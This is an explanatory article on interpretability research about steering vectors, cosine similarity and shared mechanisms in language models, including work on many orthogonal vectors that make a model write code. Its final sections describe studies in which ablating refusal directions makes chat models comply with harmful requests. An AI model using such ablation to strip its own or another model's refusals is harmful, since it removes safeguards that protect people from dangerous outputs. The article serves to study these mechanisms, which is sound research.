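# What similar directions and steering side effects show about shared mechanisms in language models

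## Directions, steering and the meaning of a shared mechanism

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It computes each token by passing the text so far through many layers of arithmetic on long lists of numbers. No engineer chose what those numbers should represent, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work it out after training. Directions are among the field's most common results. A direction is a way of shifting the numbers that goes along with a behaviour, such as refusing a request, flattering the user or answering honestly.

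Researchers who have directions for two behaviours may find that the directions are similar, or that steering the model towards one behaviour also changes the other. Either result may lead them to conclude that both behaviours depend on the same mechanism inside the model. Whether they are right matters to developers, because anyone who wants to remove flattery from a model needs to know whether its honesty or refusals will also change.

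### Activations as a running sum

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For every token, a transformer holds a list of $d$ numbers, and each of its layers adds something to that list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write out the sum in full; in slightly simpler notation it is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

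The vector $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, and $h_0$ is the token's starting vector. The term $a_k$ comes from the attention heads of layer $k$, which carry information from one token to another. The term $m_k$ comes from the layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that transforms each token's activation separately. The formula leaves out a rescaling step. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream.

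In a toy model with $d = 2$, a token starts at (1, 0). The first layer adds (0, 2) and the second adds (2, 0), so the activation becomes (3, 2). In real models, $d$ is in the thousands. Because layers only add, whatever an early layer adds stays available to every later layer unless something in between adds its opposite.

### Directions from averages

Much of the field assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, given by a unit vector $\hat v$, and that the dot product $\hat v \cdot h$ roughly measures how strongly the concept is present in the activation $h$. Barez and colleagues treat this as an approximation that holds in some settings, and list concepts that models store in curved or interacting forms instead.

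The usual way to find a direction is to subtract two averages:

$$v = \text{mean}(h \text{ on prompts with the behaviour}) - \text{mean}(h \text{ on baseline prompts}), \qquad \hat v = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

If the toy model averages (4, 1) on the prompts with the behaviour and (1, 1) on the baseline prompts, the difference is (3, 0) and the direction is (1, 0). The best-known case is the refusal direction, which comes from comparing harmful and harmless requests. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a planted hint towards a wrong option, and sorted the written reasoning by whether it mentioned the hint. They then subtracted the average activation on reasoning that didn't mention the hint from the average on reasoning that did, which gave them a direction for mentioning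 the hint.

The subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets, including unintended ones. If the harmful requests in a sample are shorter than the harmless ones, the direction will also reflect that difference in length.

### Steering, ablation and side effects

Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs, and ablation removes whatever lies along it:

$$\text{steering: } h' = h + \alpha \hat v \qquad\qquad \text{ablation: } h' = h - (\hat v \cdot h)\,\hat v$$

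If the activation is (3, 2) and the direction is (1, 0), steering at strength $\alpha = 5$ gives (8, 2) and ablation gives (0, 2). In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) follow the common practice of ablating a direction at every layer but adding or subtracting it at only one.

Nguyen and colleagues steered at one layer, on every generated token. In the largest of their three models, Gemma-3 12B, the share of answers that mentioned the hint rose from 62% to 89% on MMLU, a broad exam-style question set. The share barely changed in the smallest model.

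A cross-effect, or side effect, is the change in one behaviour when researchers steer another. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) calls the steered behaviour the source and the measured one the target. It gives the example of an earlier finding that steering a model to be more concise can also make it appear less expert.

A successful intervention proves that the direction has causal influence, but not that the model ordinarily produces the behaviour that way. Barez and colleagues point out that steering may change several features at once, or work through pathways that have little to do with a clean mechanism.

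### How large is a large cosine?

The cosine similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for orthogonal vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is about 0.71.

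A cosine of 0.2 is remarkable in thousands of dimensions, though it would not be in two, because random vectors in high-dimensional spaces are almost always close to orthogonal. If we rotate the space so that one of two random unit vectors lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages $1/d$. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so chance cosines have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.022 for $d = 2048$. Nguyen and colleagues calibrate their comparisons this way and get 0.016 to 0.020 for models with $d$ between 2,560 and 4,096.

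A cosine of 0.2 at $d = 2048$ is thus nine standard deviations from chance, but the two directions are still 78 degrees apart. A step of length 1 along one direction moves the activation by only 0.2 along the other, and the part they have in common makes up 4% of the squared length. Reporting only the statistical significance can mislead readers into thinking the directions are more similar than they are.

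Random vectors are also a very weak baseline, because directions taken from real activations come from prompts that resemble each other in ways unrelated to the behaviour. A better baseline is the similarity between two directions for the same behaviour, built from different data. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) uses this comparison for emotions in a speech model. With directions built from two separate groups of speakers, the cosine was 0.65 between the two anger directions and 0.60 between anger and surprise. A cosine of 0.60 looks like a strong link when compared with chance, but it is so close to 0.65 that the method barely distinguishes the two emotions. In the full data, roughly a third of the apparent similarity between emotions came from the voices they had in common.

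The same check can show that two directions differ by more than noise. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), directions computed from the same ten internal features on random halves of the data had a cosine similarity of 0.94. The similarity between the corresponding directions under two different framings of the task was 0.21 lower.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

Difference-in-means needs a behaviour to start from. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

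$$h \approx z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_n d_n, \qquad \text{with most } z_i = 0$$

Each dictionary vector $d_i$, with its strength $z_i$ on a given token, is an SAE feature. The activation for the word "sky" might be reconstructed as 2.1 times a feature for blue things plus 0.8 times a feature for weather. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total strength of the active features, so that the SAE uses only a few features at a time. If the same features are active during two different behaviours, that is a third kind of evidence that the behaviours share a mechanism, although some SAE features have no causal role.

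The dictionary has more entries than the activation has dimensions. This follows the hypothesis, called superposition, that models represent more concepts in an activation than it has dimensions. More than $d$ vectors cannot all be orthogonal in $d$ dimensions, so some small overlaps between features may arise only because there are more features than dimensions.

Each $d_i$ is a vector, so features can also be compared by cosine similarity. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) explains that a high cosine shows only that two features add similar vectors to the activation. The features may never be active on the same token, and neither has to affect the other.

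### Four arrangements that look alike

Suppose a model's directions for refusing a request and for adding a safety warning have a high cosine similarity, or steering along one direction changes the behavior associated with the other. At least four arrangements inside and around the model could produce such results.

| Arrangement | What the behaviours have in common | Cosine to expect | If one disables the common part |
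|---|---|---|---|
| Common representation | One internal signal, such as an estimate that the request is dangerous | Usually high | Both behaviours change |
| Common later computation | A later component that takes input from two separate signals | Any value, including zero | Both behaviours change |
| Common trigger | The prompts that set off two separate sets of machinery | Often high | The model has no such part |
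| Common scoring | The judge or scoring rule that researchers apply to the outputs | Any value | The model has no such part |

If refusals and warnings rely on a common representation of estimated danger, the directions for both include that estimate, which makes them similar. Lowering the estimate then reduces both refusals and warnings.

A shared later computation is harder to detect from the directions. Two signals can be at right angles when they leave the early layers and still reach the same attention heads. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) reports refusal vectors with cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42 that act through functionally similar circuits. A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that suffices to reproduce a behaviour. It can also be hard to tell which stage two tasks share. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) compares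 two tasks that both have yes/no answers, and notes that the overlap it finds could lie in how the model gathers evidence or only in how it handles a yes/no answer.

A common trigger is the most misleading of the four because it can produce both a high cosine and a cross-effect. Suppose that, in the toy model, refusals depend only on the first coordinate and warnings only on the second, and that prompts about weapons raise both. A researcher who contrasts these prompts with harmless ones will get a vector near (1, 1) for each behaviour, so the cosine between the two vectors will be close to 1. Steering along either vector will raise both coordinates and so increase both behaviours. But ablating only the first coordinate would stop the refusals and leave the warnings unchanged.

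Shared scoring can produce an apparent side effect without any shared mechanism in the model. If the judge that grades answers for caution gives credit for refusals, steering towards refusal will raise the caution score even when the mechanism that produces warnings has not changed. Studies of side effects are vulnerable to this problem when one judge grades every behaviour. Ong and colleagues, for instance, used a single language model to score each output on all 67 of their behaviours.

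### What counts as shared

A shared mechanism is a component that two behaviours both depend on when the model processes ordinary inputs. The component may be a direction, an SAE feature, an attention head or a larger piece of a circuit. A behaviour depends on a component if it changes when the component is changed and the rest of the model runs as usual. The definition is limited to ordinary inputs to exclude connections that exist only during steering.

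A common representation or a common later computation meets this definition, but a common trigger or common scoring does not, because the behaviours then share only a set of prompts or a grading rule. If two behaviours share a mechanism, any repair to that component will alter both, so a developer who wants to change only one has to intervene elsewhere. If they share only a trigger, a cleaner direction may be enough to separate them. If they share only a scoring rule, the remedy is to improve the rule without changing the model.

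The definition needs a safeguard because every behaviour depends on the starting vectors of the tokens, and calling those a shared mechanism of refusal and warnings would be meaningless. Li and Subramani (2026) show how serious this problem is in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. They extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models. At the level of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. At the level of single neurons, the gap was 29 points. A second method of finding circuits gave gaps of 5 and 27 points, respectively. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six circuits shared 17 components. Fourteen were entire MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text.

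Earlier work found that the circuits for two tasks shared 78% of their attention heads, and took this as a sign of a common algorithm. Li and Subramani object that such an overlap may consist of parts that every task needs. Anyone claiming a shared mechanism therefore has to specify the unit of comparison, and the claim is stronger if an intervention that affects both tasks leaves unrelated behaviours intact.

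### From cosine to mechanism, and back

Researchers repeatedly infer a shared mechanism from a large cosine and separate mechanisms from a near-zero one. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) contains both inferences. It compares steering vectors for calling a code tool, searching and asking the user a question, and finds cosines from 0.32 to 0.64. It treats high overlap as evidence that the tools draw on similar regions of the model's feature space, and low overlap as evidence that their internal signatures are distinct. It also takes the 10% of dimensions with the largest values in each vector and finds that the overlap among all three sets is 0.04 to 0.07, where 1 would mean identical sets. It concludes that the tools have little in common. But three random sets of the same size would overlap at about 0.004, so the measured overlap is more than ten times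 chance.

Even a well-calibrated cosine would not establish whether two directions share a mechanism, because their effects depend on how later layers weight the coordinates of an activation, and the cosine does not include those weights. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but a neuron with weights (1, 1) responds equally to both. The directions (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.44) have a cosine of 0.9, but a neuron with weights (0, 1) responds only to the second.

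Nguyen and colleagues built steering vectors for getting a model to admit that it used a hint, one from MMLU and another from BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles. In Gemma-3 12B, the two vectors had a cosine of only 0.04, but the BBH vector still worked on MMLU. The vectors were at layers 3 and 10, so the layers between may have turned one signal into something like the other. The vectors may equally have produced the same result through separate mechanisms, and the low cosine is compatible with either explanation. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from different question sets were more similar, with cosines of 0.30 to 0.64, but steering with them had almost no effect on two of the three sets.

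## Hundreds of orthogonal vectors that make a model write code

In 2024, Jacob G-W, then in the MATS training programme for AI safety researchers, found more than 800 mutually orthogonal vectors that each made one model answer in computer code. The vectors all act at the same layer, unlike the nearly orthogonal pair that Nguyen and colleagues found.

### Training the substitutes

The model, Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, is a small chat model whose activations have 2,048 dimensions, so at most 2,048 vectors can be mutually orthogonal. G-W began with one vector from a method by Mack and Turner, which searches for a vector of fixed length that changes the activations at layer 16 as much as possible when added at layer 8. The search has no target behaviour, but some of the vectors it finds have a recognisable effect, including one that made the model reply in Python.

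G-W then trained substitutes for that vector, one at a time. Let $\theta_0$ be the original vector, and let $Z(\theta)$ be the model's layer-16 activation, averaged over the tokens of a prompt, after steering with $\theta$ at layer 8. Each new vector $\theta_n$ had to

$$\text{minimise } \lVert Z(\theta_n) - Z(\theta_0) \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta_n \cdot \theta_i = 0 \text{ for all } i < n$$

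G-W minimised the error by gradient descent, which changes a vector in small steps. After each step, G-W removed any part of the vector that lay along any earlier vector, so the vectors stayed orthogonal up to rounding error. The target activation came from a single prompt, a request for dangerous instructions that the unsteered model refuses.

With the original vector, the model answered this prompt with a Python class. It did much the same with the 1st, 14th and 129th orthogonal vectors. With the 893rd, it wrote something that looked like JavaScript, and with the 894th, it refused and then wrote pseudo-code. From about the 1,030th vector onwards, it rarely wrote code. The search produced 1,558 vectors before the remaining ones shrank towards zero.

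The figure of 800 comes from reading the outputs. G-W also measured how much each substitute's next-token probabilities differed from the original vector's at the last token of the prompt. The difference stayed close to zero until around the 700th vector, then began to jump up and down. Most published examples use the training prompt, but G-W reports that the vectors also worked on other kinds of prompt.

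### How different inputs reach the same state

Layers 9 to 16 compute a nonlinear function of the layer-8 activation, and a neuron in those layers can respond equally to orthogonal inputs. If a neuron sums the three coordinates of a toy activation, and the model writes code when the sum rises by 3, then steering with (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) or (0, 0, 3) works equally well. The neuron also adds the same vector to the activation in all three cases.

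In a transformer, each steering vector remains part of the layer-16 activation unless a layer in between cancels it. Two layer-16 activations can still be nearly parallel if the layers in between add a much longer shared vector to both.

In a follow-up, another researcher compared the layer-16 activations that different vectors produced on a harmless question about feeding a cat. Activations from different code vectors had high cosine similarities with one another, while those from random vectors had low ones. The later code vectors, which produced code less reliably, also gave less similar activations.

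G-W trained the vectors to reproduce a particular layer-16 activation, so successful training would by itself make the activations at layer 16 nearly parallel. The follow-up adds only that they also match on a prompt not used in training. It doesn't show whether the vectors produce these activations through the same mechanism, which would require tracing circuits, as other researchers have done for refusal.

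Some evidence suggests that separately trained steering vectors can converge on similar effects even when the training objective doesn't require it. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky et al., 2025) trained steering vectors to improve mathematical reasoning, one layer at a time, and rewarded only correct answers. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average shifts that these vectors caused in the final activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 for any two layers except the last. Yet when an early vector's effect reached a later layer, it was nearly orthogonal to the vector trained for that layer.

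The last layer was the exception, with a cosine of around 0.21 to the others. Its vector mostly raised the probability of starting the answer with "To", and appending "To" to the prompt recovered about 75% of that vector's gain in accuracy. Here a low cosine did accompany a different mechanism, even though both kinds of vector improved the same score. The comparison of final activations and the experiment with "To" revealed this difference, which the angle between the vectors could not have shown.

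Sinii and colleagues also tried a version of G-W's experiment. They trained one vector at layer 14 and another at layer 15, each constrained to be orthogonal to the original reasoning vector, and neither matched its performance. They concluded that steering at different layers relies on different learned mechanisms. Two attempts can't show that no orthogonal substitute exists, and the training tasks were very different. G-W trained each vector to reproduce an exact activation, while Sinii and colleagues trained theirs to make the model solve more problems, with no target activation. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every behaviour has hundreds of interchangeable vectors.

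### Could every vector contain a little of one direction?

Perhaps the model has a single code direction, and each of the 800 vectors contains a small amount of it. The rest of each vector would make it orthogonal to the others but have no effect on the model. Several people who discussed G-W's result favoured some form of this explanation. One advantage of it is that we can calculate how much of the direction each vector could contain.

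Let $\hat d$ be the code direction and $\hat\theta_1, \dots, \hat\theta_n$ be $n$ orthogonal unit vectors, each with a cosine of at least $\delta$ to $\hat d$. The cosines are the coordinates of $\hat d$ along $n$ perpendicular axes. Their squares can't add up to more than the squared length of $\hat d$, which is 1:

$$n\delta^2 \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat\theta_i \cdot \hat d)^2 \;\le\; 1$$

The toy example reaches this limit, because each of the three steering vectors has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58, with (1, 1, 1), the direction the neuron responds to. For 800 vectors, $\delta$ is at most $1/\sqrt{800}$, or 0.035, which corresponds to an angle of 88 degrees.

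One participant in the discussion first suggested a cosine of about 0.3, but at most 11 orthogonal vectors can have a cosine that high with $\hat d$. Another participant derived a limit for nearly orthogonal vectors, which participants used to arrive at 0.05 for 800 vectors. G-W's vectors are orthogonal to within rounding error, so the lower limit for exactly orthogonal vectors, about 0.035, applies here.

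The lengths of the vectors make a tiny cosine more plausible. The original vector had a length of 7, while the substitutes needed a length of about 20. When G-W shortened some of the substitutes to 7, the model refused as usual. A vector of length 20 with a cosine of 0.035 moves the activation by 0.7 along $\hat d$. The original vector would need a cosine of 0.1 to move it equally far. (The discussion's figure was 0.15 because it started from 0.05.) Mack and Turner's method doesn't search for code in particular, so a vector that is mostly unrelated to code would not be strange.

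But 0.035 is also close to the cosines expected by chance. In 2,048 dimensions, random cosines have a standard deviation of 0.022, so about one random vector in 18 has a cosine above 0.035 with any given direction. If a small component along $\hat d$ were all that mattered, at least one in 18 random vectors of length 20 would make the model write code. The follow-up found no sign of this in its tests of random vectors, but it compared activations and did not count answers in code.

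A more serious problem is that steering with the average of the first 20 vectors left the model refusing, and the average of the first two gave code on some runs and refusals on others. If 20 vectors each move the activation by 0.7 along $\hat d$, their average also moves it by 0.7, while the unrelated parts mostly cancel. The average should therefore work at least as well as any one of them.

A reader then pointed out that averaging $n$ orthogonal vectors of length $a$ gives a vector of length $a/\sqrt{n}$. The average of eight vectors of length 20 has a length of about 7, and even the individual vectors fail at that length. When G-W multiplied the averages by $\sqrt{n}$ to restore their length, the model produced code. If the effect depended only on the component along $\hat d$, the averages would have worked without rescaling.

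The restored averages are also evidence against the opposite idea, that the model has 800 unrelated mechanisms for writing code. In a restored average of 20 vectors, each vector contributes a component of length 4.5, shorter than the length at which single vectors stopped working. Each component would presumably fail alone, but together they make the model write code, so their effects must combine somewhere in the later layers.

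One possible explanation for both results is that the response depends more on how far the activation moves within a large subspace than on the exact direction. One test would be to add half of the code vectors, subtract the other half, and rescale the result to the original length. The model should still write code if distance matters more, but not if the vectors work through a single code direction, because their components along it would roughly cancel. Averaging gave less consistent results for other behaviours. When G-W repeated the search for vectors that made the model set science problems, the rescaled averages sometimes produced a different behaviour.

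### Redundant copies or unnatural inputs

G-W proposed two explanations but was not satisfied with either. The first is that the model really represents code in many ways. Under superposition, concepts interfere with each other, and a common concept like code has to be combined with many others. Several directions for code would let the model use whichever interferes least. If so, the model would ordinarily use all of these directions, and an orthogonal pair could well belong to one mechanism.

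This explanation predicts more substitutes for common concepts than for rare ones. At first the data seemed to support this, because far fewer vectors closely matched the original's next-token probabilities when the original made the model set science problems or write as an alien species. After reading more outputs, however, G-W reported that about 800 vectors seemed to work for those behaviours too and that the probability measure had been misleading, which removed most of the support for the prediction. G-W also doubted that a model would need anything like 800 copies of one concept.

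The second explanation is that the substitutes are artificial inputs, which gradient descent found because they happen to push the later layers into the right state. The model might never produce anything like them. They are nearly three times as long as the original vector, which supports this explanation. However, G-W did not penalise long vectors during training, so shorter substitutes may exist. G-W argued that artificial inputs would probably not work on new prompts, but this argument is weak because an artificial input can work on many prompts.

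The distinction matters because steering can also activate dormant pathways, which don't count as shared mechanisms. G-W proposed testing this directly by having the unsteered model write code many times and looking for the substitute vectors in its activations. If the activations move along hundreds of these vectors whenever the model writes code, the case for redundancy is much stronger, but if they move along only a few, most of the 800 are probably artefacts of the search. The discussion includes no results from such a test.

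Another participant suggested starting the search from a difference-in-means vector for code. If there is one true direction and this vector lies close to it, the search should find far fewer orthogonal substitutes, because the first vector would already account for most of the sum of squares. The test would also show whether the result depends on the unusual way the original vector was found.

### A theorem on non-identifiability

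If many vectors have the same effect, no test of the model's outputs can single out one of them as the true representation. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, set out to prove this in general. They call two vectors $v$ and $v'$ observationally equivalent if, for every prompt and every steering strength $\alpha$, the layers after the intervention produce the same output:

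$$F(h + \alpha v) = F(h + \alpha v')$$

Their theorem applies when researchers can read and change the activations at one layer. According to the theorem, every steering vector then has infinitely many equivalents that are not just longer or shorter versions of it. This result requires three assumptions: the later layers are smooth enough to approximate by a linear function; the prompts vary enough that different strengths of a trait, such as formality, produce distinguishable activations; and at least some changes to the activation affect the output.

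The main argument uses the linear approximation. For small steps, steering changes the model's scores for the next token (its logits) by about $\alpha J v$, where the matrix $J$, called the Jacobian, records how strongly each logit responds to each coordinate of the activation. If $v_0$ is a vector to which the logits don't respond at all, then $J v_0 = 0$ and

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

Adding any multiple of $v_0$ to $v$ therefore leaves the approximate output unchanged. In a three-dimensional example from the paper, the output depends only on the first two coordinates, so the third can take any value.

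The argument works only if such a $v_0$ exists, which the three assumptions don't guarantee. A typical $J$ has about 50,000 rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and 4,000 columns, so every direction could easily have at least a slight effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that their proof needs at least one inert direction, and cite earlier findings that networks are sensitive to relatively few directions. $J$ also changes from prompt to prompt, so the same direction must be inert on all of them. The argument supports the more modest claim that adding a direction to a steering vector makes little difference where the model is nearly insensitive to that direction.

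The paper's second argument doesn't need the approximation. Transforming a layer's activations by any invertible matrix $A$ and undoing the transformation in the next layer's weights leaves the network's output unchanged but changes the steering vector from $v$ to $Av$. But $v$ and $Av$ then belong to two networks with different weights, so the argument doesn't show whether two vectors in the same fixed model are equivalent. The paper concedes that the symmetry is of no use in a frozen model.

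To estimate how many directions are inert, the paper gives an effective rank (roughly, the number of directions along which activations mainly vary) of 57 out of 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B and 139 out of 2,048 for Qwen2.5-3B. These numbers are computed from activations on 200 prompts, not from the Jacobian, so they describe where activations usually lie. The model may well respond when steering pushes an activation somewhere else. With one activation per prompt, the effective rank also could not exceed 200.

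Venkatesh and Kurapath used difference-in-means vectors for formality, politeness and humour, each from 50 pairs of prompts, in the same two models. They steered with each vector $v$, then with a version of $v$ that included a random orthogonal component, and scored the answers using lists of marker words and some stylistic features. They measured the difference in scores between the two with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and counted anything below 0.2 as negligible. Over ten random components per trait, the mean Cohen's d was 0.080 for Qwen and 0.100 for Llama.

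Those numbers are weaker support than they seem, because steering with the random component alone produced answers that scored between 95.9% and 100.6% as high as with $v$. According to the theory, that component is inert, so the answers should have been no more formal or funny than without steering. Most likely, $v$ itself hardly changed the scores, in which case almost any vector would have passed the test. The scores under $v$ and the modified vector were also only weakly correlated, at 0.02 to 0.41, although the paper had predicted a high correlation.

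A second experiment used prompts from other topics, genres and safety-related situations as well as the standard templates. Cohen's d ranged from 0.21 to 0.63 over 24 combinations of model, trait and prompt type, so all 24 values exceed the limit of 0.2, and seven are above 0.5. By Venkatesh and Kurapath's own criterion, the vectors had measurably different effects, although they interpret these values as continued equivalence.

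The paper also compares logits, which does not depend on the word lists. It divides the change in logits from adding an orthogonal component to $v$ by the change from replacing $v$ with a random vector of the same length. The ratio was between 0.49 and 0.90, and the paper treats any value below 1 as support for the theory. However, replacing $v$ with a random vector moves the activation about $\sqrt{2}$ times as far as adding an orthogonal component of equal length. The ratio would therefore be about 0.71 even if the model responded equally to all directions and none were inert. The three values for Qwen (0.75, 0.76 and 0.90) are above 0.71, so they are not evidence of inert directions. The values for Llama, which range from 0.49 to 0.65, are below it and are weak evidence.

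G-W's vectors are better evidence that very different vectors can have the same effect, because each one visibly changed what the model wrote. They also show the limits of the linear argument. The averages had to be rescaled, which would not have been necessary if all 800 vectors worked through one shared component and the rest of each vector had no effect.

### Vectors from different random seeds

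G-W forced the vectors apart, but vectors can also end up apart without that constraint. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained steering vectors for a task in which Gemma 3 12B has to work out what a hidden function does. The training examples contain inputs and outputs of a Python function with a meaningless six-letter name, and the test is whether the model can then describe the function in words or code. Adding a single trained vector to the activations at the name was enough to pass, and did at least as well on this task as fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights.

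For one of the functions, Wang and colleagues repeated the training five times with different random seeds, and the resulting vectors had low cosine similarities with each other. The vectors were also unlike the obvious candidate, which is the average activation for the function's real name, such as "divide_by_four", minus the activation for the meaningless name. A learned vector was no more similar to the candidate for its own function than to the candidates for other functions.

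Part of the difference between the five vectors may be left over from their starting points rather than reflect five separate ways of representing the function. Each run began with a random vector of length 1, and these vectors were almost orthogonal. Training changes a vector only where the change improves the answers, and nothing in this set-up shrank the rest. Suppose every run had added exactly the same useful vector to its random start. The final cosine would be about 0.5 if the useful vector had length 1, and only 0.2 if it had length 0.5. To separate the two explanations, one could subtract each starting vector before comparing the results, or start every run from zero, as Sinii and colleagues did with their reasoning vectors.

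Vectors computed from averages are much more reproducible. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares difference-in-means vectors from small samples with a reference vector from 500 pairs of activations. For most behaviours, 100 pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.9. The small samples seem to come from the same 500 pairs, which would raise the cosine somewhat.

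*CircuitSteer* (2026) reports similar stability for vectors built from SAE features in Gemma-2-2B. Steering vectors built from two different draws of example prompts had average cosines of 0.90 for toxicity and 0.97 for sycophancy. The circuits behind those vectors agreed much less. For sycophancy, the two draws shared only 58% of their combined connections. Averaging over many features hides such differences, so almost identical vectors can come from different circuits.

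The reproducibility of difference-in-means vectors is useful, but it comes from the method. Subtracting two averages gives one particular vector, no matter how many others would steer the model equally well. A low cosine between the difference-in-means vectors for two behaviours shows that the average activations differ in different ways, but not that every vector that can produce the first behaviour is far from every vector that can produce the second. For vectors found by training, even the first conclusion is unsafe until researchers have compared several seeds for the same behaviour.

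## Orthogonal refusal directions that change each other

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each, ablating the refusal direction stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made the model refuse even harmless ones. At the time, refusal therefore seemed to have a single direction with no substitutes. They concluded that this direction mediates refusal, meaning that a harmful request influences whether the model refuses through its effect on this direction.

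These experiments showed that one direction can switch refusal on and off, but not whether others can too. Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient descent to look for others in seven models. They trained directions so that adding one would make refusals more likely, while ablating it would make the model comply with harmful requests and leave its answers to harmless ones unchanged. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the original direction raised compliance with harmful requests, as scored by a judge model, from 2.5% to 78.6%, and ablating a trained direction raised it to 79.9%.

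Ablating the original direction lowered Gemma's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by 8.0 points, while ablating the trained direction lowered it by 4.4. Since both ablations had almost the same effect on refusal, much of the 8.0-point drop can't be an inevitable result of removing refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues also found sets of up to five orthogonal directions whose mixtures control refusal, as long as no direction has a negative weight. They call the set of all such mixtures a cone. The result resembles G-W's rescaled averages of code vectors, except that here the training explicitly rewarded mixtures that controlled refusal.

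### Orthogonality holds at one layer

It is tempting to treat orthogonal directions as independent, and at the layer of the intervention this is correct. If $\hat r$ and $\hat v$ are orthogonal, ablating $\hat v$ leaves the component along $\hat r$ exactly as it was:

$$\hat r \cdot h' = \hat r \cdot \big(h - (\hat v \cdot h)\,\hat v\big) = \hat r \cdot h - (\hat v \cdot h)(\hat r \cdot \hat v) = \hat r \cdot h$$

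In a toy example, the activation is (3, 2), with $\hat v$ = (1, 0) and $\hat r$ = (0, 1). Ablating $\hat v$ gives (0, 2), which leaves the component along $\hat r$ at 2. But if the next layer has a neuron that adds the first coordinate to the second when the first is positive, the activation becomes (3, 5) without the ablation and stays at (0, 2) with it. The ablation therefore lowers the component along $\hat r$ after that layer from 5 to 2. If the neuron subtracted instead, the ablation would raise it from −1 to 2.

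A linear layer could do the same, but in a nonlinear layer the interaction may appear only on some prompts. For example, if a neuron responds to the first coordinate only when that coordinate exceeds 4, the two directions would be independent at (3, 2) but not at (5, 2).

Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by training a refusal direction orthogonal to the original one. They ran 128 harmful instructions through the model normally, then with each direction ablated in turn. At every layer, they measured how strongly the model expressed the other direction by taking the cosine between that direction and the last token's activation. Each ablation lowered the other direction's expression in the later layers. Orthogonal directions also interacted in two other models, tested on harmful instructions from a different collection.

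The cosine is an imperfect measure of expression because it also depends on the length of the activation. In the toy example, ablating $\hat v$ raises the cosine with $\hat r$ from 0.55 to 1 at the same layer, although the component along $\hat r$ hasn't changed. This distortion is small if $\hat v$ makes up little of the activation, and it can't explain a fall in the cosine. But the cosine would fall if the ablation made later layers add more in unrelated directions. Dot products would show whether the component along $\hat r$ had shrunk.

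If it did shrink, one possible reason is that the directions belong to successive stages of one computation. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) gives an example in Llama-3.1-8B. On a task about months, a representation that combines three parts of the problem normally strengthens sharply around layer 18. Ablating an earlier representation that combines only two parts, at layer 15, prevented this rise and left the later representation much weaker.

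The refusal directions affected each other. This fits better with later components that read both and write to both than with a simple chain, where removing the later stage can't change the earlier one. If such components exist and also work this way on ordinary inputs, two orthogonal directions would share a mechanism in the sense used here.

### Representational independence

Wollschläger and colleagues concluded that independence needs a stricter definition than orthogonality. They call two directions representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the expression of the other unchanged at every layer considered. Let $h_\ell$ be the normal activation at layer $\ell$, and $h_\ell^{-v}$ the activation at that layer when $\hat v$ is ablated throughout the model. The definition requires, for every layer $\ell$ in the chosen set,

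$$\cos(h_\ell, \hat r) = \cos(h_\ell^{-v}, \hat r) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos(h_\ell, \hat v) = \cos(h_\ell^{-r}, \hat v)$$

In practice, they trained new refusal directions with a penalty on the squared differences between the two sides, over the first 90% of the layers. The penalty pushes the two sides toward equality but doesn't guarantee it. They excluded the last layers because a penalty there would have restricted the model's output too much.

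The search produced five directions, each trained to be independent of the original and all earlier ones. Results varied a lot between training runs, so Wollschläger and colleagues trained five candidates for each direction and kept the best. Ablating any of the chosen directions reduced refusals more than ablating a random vector, although directions found later tended to have weaker effects. Ablating only the first of the five brought compliance with harmful requests to about 36%, less than half the rate from ablating the original direction in Gemma 2 2B.

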